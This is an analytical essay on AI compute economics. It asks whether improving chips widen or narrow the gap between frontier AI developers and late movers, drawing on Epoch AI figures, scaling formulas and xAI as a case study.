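# Does hardware progress make it harder for late movers to catch up in AI?

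## What does it mean to catch up, and how could better chips prevent it?

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models by running enormous calculations on specialised computer chips. Each year the chips improve and the companies buy more of them. The most capable models at a given date are called the frontier, and they come from a handful of firms that started early and spent heavily. A company or country that started later, or whose models are less capable, is a follower (or late mover). People who study this competition disagree about how steady progress in chips affects followers. Some think it puts the early investors too far ahead to catch, while others think it makes last year's frontier so cheap to reproduce that no lead can last. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "catch up" to mean different things.

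### From money to a better model

An AI model like the ones behind chatbots is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters repeatedly until the function predicts its training data well, for example the next word of a text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications).

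Sarah Constantin's article *The Transistor Cliff* (Asterisk, 2023) explains that the total number of operations in a training run is the product of four things: how long the training lasts, how many chips it uses, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

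Developers want this number to be large because of the scaling law, an empirical regularity. A model with more parameters can pick up more patterns, more training data gives it more patterns to pick up, and both require more operations. OpenAI reported in 2020 that a model trained with ten times the compute had a "loss" (a measure of how far off its predictions are) about 11 percent lower. It is hard to say what that improvement means in practice, so *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates performance, which can be measured directly, from capabilities, the problems that a model can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while a capability such as writing working code may appear rather suddenly. Pilz and colleagues also warn that compute alone does not guarantee either, since a large training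 run is hard to engineer and needs people who can do it.

Most people would credit Moore's Law for making operations cheaper. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Strictly, Moore's Law is about how many transistors fit on a chip. *China Chips and Moore's Law* (2023), from the newsletter Stratechery, distinguishes it from the looser belief that computers will always get both faster and cheaper, which is what most people mean by "Moore's Law".

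Buyers with a budget care about price-performance, which is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. It doesn't always follow Moore's Law. When the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved to a new generation of chips in 2020, it fitted about 50% more transistors into each square millimetre, but the price of a finished silicon wafer rose by even more. By Stratechery's rough figures, the price of a billion transistors rose from $1.45 to $1.74 even though Moore's Law held, then fell again with the following generation. Price-performance can also improve without smaller transistors, because a designer can get more useful operations per dollar by specialising a chip for AI or letting it calculate with less precise numbers.

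Besides better chips, progress comes from researchers finding ways to train a model to the same standard with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a given level of performance requires. Suppose a new method needs a quarter of the operations of an old one. A developer who uses 10^25 operations with the new method gets a model that would have required 4 × 10^25 with the old. That second figure is the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) expresses the same idea as how far one would have had to scale up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018.

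Effective compute is much harder to define than a count of operations because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, one has to choose a measure of performance before calling two models equal. The word "algorithmic" is also too narrow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and suggests that the data probably accounts for most of the gain. The gain can also vary with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f grows with C, a method might reduce the compute needed by a factor of three in a small training run and thirty in a large one, so a follower with little compute would benefit less from the same idea.

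These pieces form a chain. Pilz and colleagues write it as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, f_h turns dollars into operations (price-performance), f_a turns operations into performance (algorithmic efficiency), and p is the performance that comes out. Both functions improve with time. In round and again invented numbers, $100 million at 10^18 operations per dollar buys 10^26 operations, and if methods have become four times as efficient since the reference date, the developer has 4 × 10^26 of effective compute to work with. A follower can fall short at any link: fewer dollars, fewer operations per dollar, or poorer methods.

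### Three ways of being behind

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. One difficulty is that there is no single unit for measuring a lead in AI.

The compute ratio, R, is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's at the same date. The time lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability. The capability gap is the difference in their measured performance at the same date, for example in test points. These three measures can change independently.

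Imagine a leader that always has 16 times the follower's effective compute. The leader starts with 1 unit in year 0 and doubles its effective compute every year, reaching 16 units in year 4. After that, effective compute quadruples every year for both the leader and the follower.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Compute ratio | When the leader was at the follower's level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
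| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 | year 0 | 4 years |
| 5 | 64 | 4 | 16 | year 2 | 3 years |
| 6 | 256 | 16 | 16 | year 4 | 2 years |
| 7 | 1,024 | 64 | 16 | year 5 | 2 years |

The lag halves even though the ratio between the leader and the follower hasn't changed. Growing by a factor of 16 took the leader four years when it doubled every year, but takes only two now that it quadruples every year. If progress slows down instead, the lag grows while the ratio stays the same.

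The other measures give different results for the same two companies. The leader's absolute advantage grows from 15 units to 960, a factor of sixty-four. If each doubling of effective compute adds one point on some test, the capability gap is four points in every row. Depending on the measure, it can be correct to say that the follower is catching up, holding its distance or falling further behind.

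The time lag can itself be measured in two ways, which the blogger scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In year 4 of the example, the backward-looking gap is four years, but the forward-looking gap is two, because the follower reaches the leader's 16 units in year 6. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because the other requires a forecast. scaling01 also notes that a follower may catch up in one field, such as programming, and remain behind in others.

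This matters in practice. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) describes the US as having a nine-to-one advantage over China in computing capacity but a lead of only a few months in research and development. (The nine-to-one ratio counts hardware without adjusting for methods, so it is not quite R.) These two figures are compatible. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), each further step in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a very large compute advantage can amount to a modest lead in time.

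### Two claims about hardware progress

The argument that leaders keep their advantage starts from the frontier's exponential growth. A follower that takes two years to match today's best model will still be two years behind when it does. To catch up, it has to grow faster than the leader for years, while the leader has more chips, more revenue to buy the next ones, and more practice using them. *Capital and industry*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a country-sized budget takes one to two years to become working compute, and that by then the incumbents have copied any clever method the newcomer brought and are running it at a larger scale. On this view, early investment creates a lead that latecomers cannot close, and faster chips make the problem worse because they speed up the frontier.

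The same argument has been made about the chip industry itself. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow, where scientists copied chips smuggled out of California. Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US in the Chip Cold War* attributes the failure of this strategy to Moore's Law. The historian Chris Miller says there that the Soviets did succeed in copying, but that copying left them behind because Silicon Valley moved so fast. In Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, he says that even if China managed to build its own version of today's most advanced chipmaking machines within five years, it would still be well behind, because the Western toolmakers would have moved on. Stratechery argues that for the United States, refusing to sell a rival the best chips only makes sense if Moore's Law continues,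 because then the chips of five or ten years from now will be so much better that the gap widens by itself.

Zelenograd is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Its engineers were trying to make chips, while a company that wants to train a model can normally buy them and so benefits from Moore's Law like everyone else. The fast pace of chip progress was also only one of the Soviet industry's problems. It had no large civilian market to pay for research, and the CIA made sure that many of the chips the Soviets obtained were faulty.

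The opposite claim starts from the same exponential progress but considers the cost of matching a fixed achievement of today's frontier. That cost falls every year as the necessary chips get cheaper and methods become more efficient. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X". At first only the largest investor can afford to train a model that has it, then a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual can. On this view, the pioneer pays more than anyone who follows, for a capability that will soon be nearly free.

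A follower can save on research and data as well as chips. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind the leader to keep up with far less effort. A laboratory that trails by a few months can use methods that others have already proven and buy specialised training data after the price has dropped. If waiting makes everything cheaper, a head start begins to lose value immediately, and faster chips speed up that loss.

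Pilz and colleagues argue that both claims are true. They call the falling price of a fixed level of performance the access effect. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys higher performance over time, for the leader as well as the follower. By the time the follower reaches the leader's old level, the leader has moved ahead. Whether the follower has caught up depends on what it wanted. A firm that needs software to read handwritten digits has no use for a better model than one that already reads them almost perfectly, so the access effect is enough for it to catch up. A trading firm makes its money by being a little faster than its rivals, so last year's frontier performance may be worth very little to it.

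So the pessimistic claim holds only if chips improve rapidly and the leader gets the improvements earlier than the follower, gets more of them, or benefits from them in some way the follower cannot share. Whether any of these is true depends a good deal on who the follower is.

### Three kinds of follower

The equal follower has as much money as the leader and can buy the same chips at the same price on the same day, but it started later. An example would be a very rich technology company that decides this year to build frontier models. It lacks the buildings full of chips, trained staff, customers and experience that the leader has accumulated. How easily it can catch up depends on how much of that stays valuable when the next generation of chips comes out.

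The poorer follower can also buy the newest chips, but fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses the term "compute-poor" for companies whose competitors have ten times more compute. Every improvement in price-performance increases the amount of compute that the follower and the leader can buy by the same proportion.

The restricted follower may have plenty of money but cannot buy the newest chips because a government forbids the sale. Chinese developers under American export controls are the usual example. They get fewer operations per dollar than the leader does, and they do not automatically benefit when chips improve elsewhere.

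Real followers often fit more than one of these types. Many Chinese labs are both poorer and restricted, and some get around part of the restriction by renting chips in other countries. The three types are still worth distinguishing, because an argument that is sound for one may fail for another. Stratechery's argument for a widening gap, for instance, applies only to followers that cannot buy the new chips.

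## How much of the growth in AI computing comes from better chips, and how much from more money?

All three kinds of follower are trying to catch up with leading developers, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year. Blaming Moore's Law for this assumes that most of the growth comes from better chips. That assumption is easy to check, because a developer that uses more compute must get more operations for each dollar, spend more dollars, or both.

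### Subtracting the rates

The growth factor of compute equals the growth factor of spending times that of price-performance. If compute grows fivefold in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as it did a year earlier, spending has grown by a factor of about 3.3 (5 ÷ 1.5). Many sources give doubling times instead, which are easiest to work with when converted to doublings per year, because those can be added and subtracted.

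Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, provides a worked example. At the time, compute for the largest models was doubling every 7.0 months and the price-performance of AI chips every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Per year, that makes:

- Compute: 12 ÷ 7.0 = 1.714 doublings
- Price-performance: 12 ÷ 25.2 = 0.476 doublings
- Spending: 1.714 − 0.476 = 1.238 doublings

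The cost of a frontier training run therefore doubled every 12 ÷ 1.238 = 9.7 months, close to the ten months Scharre gives. Better chips accounted for 0.476 of the 1.714 annual doublings in computing, or 28 percent, and higher spending accounted for the rest.

Newer estimates of growth in both training compute and chip performance per dollar are higher. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that spending grows 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5 for training costs. Over three years at these rates, compute grows 125-fold, with better chips accounting for a factor of 3.3 and higher spending for a factor of 38.

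*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of more than 500 systems, attributes the growth in training compute primarily to larger supercomputers and reports that the largest have over 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars. By Epoch AI's figures, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13. The same subtraction used for training runs implies that their price-performance doubled about every 29 months. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter across the industry has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

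| What is growing | Compute per year | Operations per dollar | Spending | Chips' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (Scharre) | 3.3× | 1.39× | 2.4× | 28% |
| Frontier training runs (Epoch AI) | 5× | 1.49× | 3.4× | 25% |
| Leading AI supercomputers (Epoch AI) | 2.5× | 1.33× | 1.9× | 31% |
| All newly sold AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2.5× | 1.49× | 1.7× | 44% |

As a rough check on the bottom row, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, at about 70 percent a year, which matches the factor of 1.7 in the table. Chips account for more of the growth in that row because the industry's total spending grows more slowly than spending on frontier training runs. The leading labs have been taking a larger share of the world's chips each year. OpenAI's computing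 power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

The estimate that better chips account for a quarter of the growth is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold a year for growth in training compute, and a range of 36 to 66 percent a year for growth in chip price-performance. Combining the extremes puts the chips' share between 17 and 37 percent.

Lower precision could raise the chips' share a little. Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the precision of its arithmetic shows no improvement on this measure. A developer that can train with less precise numbers gets a saving that the 49 percent figure leaves out. If it halved its precision once in three years and got the full doubling in speed, the chips' share for those years would be about 39 percent, and money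 would still account for most of the growth.

"Money" here also includes longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the scaling since 2018. Renting the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so longer runs fall under spending in the subtraction.

### What still makes chips better

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, began selling its P100 in 2016. Its newer GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI calculates as a 37-fold gain per dollar. Only part of this gain comes from fitting more transistors on a chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists better chip architecture and lower-precision arithmetic as two other main sources.

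Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles how many operations a chip can perform per second. Over the past decade, the usual formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little or no room to shrink them further. Transistors are also approaching the scale of individual atoms.

Moore's Law has been more reliable in its strict sense, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip, than in its looser sense, which concerns computing performance per dollar. Transistors are still getting smaller, but AI chip performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

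The 1.7-year doubling time since 2023 isn't enough to establish that price-performance is improving faster than before, because it comes from a short record with only one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Counting operations also misses some of what buyers now pay for. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory beside the processor, at 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a single package, and large models also need fast connections between packages. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the number of operations the world's AI chips could perform grew to 2.6 times its previous level in a year, but their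 capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times once Epoch took memory and communication into account. The hardware may therefore be improving faster for running models than the figures for training suggest.

Prices also depend on who is buying. At Google's own cost, its TPU v6e chip gives nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times that of the H100. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google, because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. A company rich enough to design its own chips can avoid that margin and get more computing for its money, even without better chip technology.

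### What it costs to enter

Epoch AI estimates that the compute to train GNMT, a leading translation model, cost about $200,000 in 2016. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates of the record cost of a training run and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026.

This is much slower than Epoch's 3.5-fold a year, which would have raised the cost about 65-fold in the same time. Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, and the largest run it knew of in mid-2026 was still Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year before. The actual largest run is therefore at least as large as Grok 4's, and may be much larger.

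Scharre's 2024 rates have held up fairly well against these numbers. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. Over that period, computing would have grown 16-fold if it doubled every 7.0 months, or 43-fold if it grew fivefold each year. Scharre expected cost growth to slow as training runs approached what private companies can afford. He assumed the doubling time would lengthen by 1.5 months each year, a figure he acknowledged was arbitrary. If the doubling time was ten months at GPT-4's release, costs would rise roughly tenfold by July 2026, as in Poleg's chart. The missing data may partly explain the match. At any of the rates discussed here, a training cost of $500 million in 2026 would grow to at least $1 billion in 2027.

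Of the older forecasts Scharre reviews, those that treated a brief spurt as a trend were less accurate. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used an estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months to calculate that a single training run would cost more than US GDP by May 2027 at the latest. They meant this as evidence that the pace couldn't last, and it didn't. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of $300 million to $1 billion by 2025 looks much more accurate.

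But a newcomer needs more than the price of one run. Scharre estimated that when a final training run cost tens of millions of dollars, the full cost was around $100 million, because developers also pay for earlier runs and experiments. They then need compute to serve their customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic, its closest rival, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

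The largest AI data centres have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 a Meta site held the record, at 760,000, and Epoch AI puts the growth at 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has since reached an estimated 1.5 million. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion before it opens.

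In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers would spend nearly $700 billion that year, some of it on leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch expects worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world GDP.

A late mover can rent computing power instead of owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A late mover that rents avoids the $38 billion upfront cost, but still needs investors or customers to cover an annual bill the size of Anthropic's.

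### What could slow it down, and who would gain

AI companies can't buy more computing capacity than the industry can build, however much they spend. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, when an executive at the memory maker Micron called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the business. According to an Epoch AI *Data Insight*, memory and advanced packaging limited production that year, rather than the processors themselves.

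Computation per watt has improved at about the same rate as computation per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same demand for power. A company that triples its spending on chips therefore needs about three times as much electricity.

Construction takes longer as projects grow. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for its compute at different levels of investment:

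| Investment in compute | Main task | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Expand a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

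Each tenfold increase in compute adds an estimated year to the time a project takes. Investors want to see returns before they fund the next expansion, so longer projects delay further growth. Epoch calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster, which the trend would have produced around 2030, might not exist until 2035. Determined builders can work faster. Colossus 1 took 122 days, but it needed only about 300 megawatts of power. Epoch's newer estimate for gigawatt sites is still about two years.

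The leading labs have postponed some of these limits by taking a growing share of existing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its AI capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

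Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI computing. But capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would increasingly have to borrow or draw on savings.

Whether a slowdown in compute growth helps followers depends on its cause. If chips stop improving and everyone's compute grows more slowly by the same proportion, the time lag between leader and follower grows even though the ratio of their compute stays constant. Assuming equally good methods, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is 1.4 years ahead when compute grows fivefold a year, and 3.3 years ahead once growth has settled at a doubling each year.

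Limits on project size would hurt the leader first. A follower that needs a $3 billion data centre can have it in a year or two, while a leader that needs new chip factories waits four or five. If the leader's compute stopped growing and the follower's kept doubling every year, the follower would close a tenfold gap in 3.3 years. This mostly helps a rich follower, since each doubling still costs money.

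A shortage of chips probably favours the companies that already have them. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026. This hurts poorer followers most because they have to rent at the new price, while incumbents with large fleets and long contracts can keep working. The shortages of 2025 and 2026 seem to hold back followers more than they limit the leader, so for now I don't expect them to help followers much.

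### Is "Moore's Law" the right name for the barrier?

Hardware progress mostly doesn't make it harder for a follower to catch up if it can buy the newest chips. Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute, and smaller transistors account for only part of that quarter. If spending had stayed flat, compute would have grown 49 percent a year, and a tenfold increase would have taken almost six years instead of 17 months. If chips had stopped improving and developers had still increased compute fivefold each year, their costs would have risen fivefold a year instead of 3.4-fold. On this accounting, hardware progress makes the frontier cheaper to enter than it would otherwise be.

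The accounting leaves out why companies spend so much. Axios points to the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending goes up. Few companies would pay $38 billion for a data centre full of 2016 chips, so some of the growth in spending is an indirect effect of better hardware. Subtracting one growth rate from another can't show how much.

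Even so, every buyer benefits from a lower price per operation, while very few can spend $50 billion a year. The name fits better for a follower that cannot buy the new chips, because it misses the 49 percent annual improvement that everyone else gets.

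## If everyone can buy the newest chips, what is an early start worth?

A follower with the same money and access to chips as the leader lacks only what the leader acquired in earlier years. How much the leader's older chips still matter depends mainly on how fast its stock of chips grows, and at recent growth rates they matter little. Experienced staff and sites with electricity hold their value better than old chips do.

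### How fast a stock of chips loses weight

Suppose a leader's installed compute grows by a factor G every year. A year ago it had 1/G of what it has now. Even if all those older chips still work, they make up only 1/G of the present stock, so the share less than a year old is

1 − 1/G.

Over a longer period, the chips the leader already had t years ago make up G^(−t) of today's stock, and it has bought the rest since. A newcomer that starts with nothing and matches every purchase the leader makes for t years therefore holds a share

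1 − G^(−t)

of the leader's stock. The length of the head start does not appear in the formula. If growth is steady, a leader that began ten years before the newcomer is no harder to match than one that began three years before.

| Yearly growth of the leader's stock (G) | Newcomer's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 17% | 31% | 42% | 12.6 years |
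| 1.49× | 33% | 55% | 70% | 5.8 years |
| 2.5× | 60% | 84% | 94% | 2.5 years |
| 3.3× | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.9 years |

A growth factor of 1.2 might describe a mature industry, where owning old equipment remains an advantage for more than a decade. A leader that spent the same amount every year would get a factor of 1.49 from better chips alone.

The two higher factors are much closer to current data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. The 2.5-fold growth in quarterly additions since 2024 is probably the better guide to the present. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but cannot yet tell whether it is only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. A newcomer starting today would need about two and a half years to reach 90 percent, or longer if growth keeps slowing.

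Estimated sales are close to what the formula predicts. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. Buyers acquired 11.6 million of those, or 70 percent, in the final twelve months, which matches the prediction for G = 3.3. The final two years account for 94 percent, slightly more than the predicted 91, partly because the estimates leave out chips sold before 2022.

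Individual leaders can grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A company that started from nothing in January 2024 and matched OpenAI's additions would have had 94 percent of OpenAI's capacity two years later, despite OpenAI's eight-year head start.

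However, the newcomer has to match purchases that grow every year. If the leader starts with 1 unit of compute and G is 3.3, the leader buys 2.3 units in the first year, 7.6 in the second and 25 in the third. The newcomer's first order is more than twice all the compute the leader started with. If the newcomer stops buying after two years, it goes from having 91 percent as much compute as the leader to 28 percent within another year.

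Better chips make this somewhat cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, a 3.3-fold increase in compute purchases raises the bill only 2.2-fold. The newcomer also avoids paying for the leader's early chips, which provided less compute per dollar. At these rates, matching the leader's purchases for two years costs about 80 percent of what the leader has ever spent on chips and provides 91 percent of the leader's compute. But most of the newcomer's catch-up comes from the growth in spending. If both companies' budgets stayed flat, two years of matching would give the newcomer only 55 percent of the leader's compute.

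### Should a newcomer wait for better chips?

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when it makes sense to wait for next year's chips because they will be better value. The paper, from the University of Arizona's observatory, is partly a joke (it took two days to write, according to a footnote), but the mathematics is sound.

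They imagine someone with a fixed budget who will buy one computer and run one long calculation on it. Computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. The calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. After a wait of s months, the same money buys a computer that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes after

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If a job would take N months on today's chips and computing speed doubles every 18 months, each month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the run, at first by about N × ln 2 / 18 months. That saving is more than a month only if N is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26. In general, waiting gets the job done sooner only if running it on today's chips would take longer than the doubling time divided by ln 2.

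If a job would take more than 26 months on today's computer, the best plan is to wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months today is best started in a year. It then finishes 38 months from now, a little over three months sooner than if it had started immediately. A ten-year calculation is best started in 40 months, and it then finishes about five and a half years from now instead of ten.

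*Simulations* (2012), an article on the pitfalls of computer simulation, makes the same argument and warns that Moore's Law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Slower progress makes waiting less attractive. The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently improved by 49 percent a year. At that rate, it doubles every 21 months and the threshold is 30 months.

Training runs are far shorter than that. Based on figures in *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 30.8 million chip-hours on 16,000 H100s, or about 80 days. Waiting a month for better chips would have shortened the run by less than three days. Even if chips and methods together made each dollar go five times as far every year, the threshold would still be seven and a half months.

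Runs are this short because a developer can divide the work among more chips, while the astronomers' imaginary buyer has only one computer. A developer can also buy chips now and better ones next year. The calculation also leaves out competition, since a company that waits gives its rivals time to release better models and sign up customers.

Lu models the choice between buying a large fleet at once and improving its efficiency over time. In Lu's model, reducing an AI model's loss by 32 percent takes about 3,000 times the compute of the first year. A fleet that never changes adds the same amount of compute each year, so it would need about 3,000 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years, and if it doubles every six months, about six. This thought experiment holds electricity use constant and counts better algorithms as part of efficiency, but it illustrates why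 a leader can't rely on an early purchase for long.

### What happened when xAI tried it

Elon Musk's xAI is about as close to an equal follower as any real company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) dates its launch to 2023, eight years after OpenAI's founding. It had plenty of money and could buy Nvidia's best chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI tried to arrange to train its Grok 3 model on Oracle's cloud, then decided that buying its own chips would be faster.

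xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, and by September 2024 it had about as much computing capacity as all of OpenAI nine months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it had 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, roughly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024. A company that matched OpenAI's additions throughout 2024 would have ended the year with 73 percent of OpenAI's capacity, so xAI bought less than the formula requires and still closed much of the gap. The second phase needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Colossus 1 remained the largest known AI data centre until June 2025, when an Amazon site used by Anthropic overtook it.

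The models took longer to catch up. Even Grok 4's training run, the largest known, did not secure a lasting lead. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave xAI's new model 61 points on an index that combines many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63. Grok 4.3 had scored 23 points less, so xAI had caught up considerably in two releases.

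By late October xAI was behind again. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The best score was 58. Google was the next company, and its best model scored 50, so any xAI model in the ranking was at least eight points behind the leader. The two versions use different tests, which may explain part of the drop since August.

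Musk has repeatedly expected to catch up within months. In September he predicted a model as good as the leaders' best in two to three months and "pole position" in about six, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves* and *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. On 10 November he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. He expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 in another two or three months, but Anthropic had released a stronger model the day before.

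A shortage of chips doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026 (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*), now rents computing capacity to xAI's competitors, including all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but had seen eightyfold.

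One unnamed customer paid about $1.52 billion for Colossus capacity in the second quarter of 2026, more than half of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue, according to the Russian-language report *Илон Маск заявил о росте вычислительных мощностей SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic, which has the better models, was short of chips, while xAI's owner had chips to rent out.

This is a single case, and few founders can raise money as easily as Musk. It is also unclear how much of SpaceX's computing power xAI uses for its own training. Still, xAI built the world's largest AI data centre in less than two years, but more than three years after its founding it has not established a lead in models.

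### How long do old chips stay useful?

The stock formula assumes that the leader never retires a chip. Retiring old chips would reduce the leader's advantage, so the newcomer's shares in the table are minimums. Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its estimates because new purchases are so much larger than any losses.

Colossus 1 suggests that chips remain useful for at least two years. Musk lists 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s at the site, according to Asianet Newsable, so most are from the generation that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Anthropic rents them to answer its subscribers' requests. This is inference, or running finished models, and a chip can still do it when it is no longer the best choice for a large training run.

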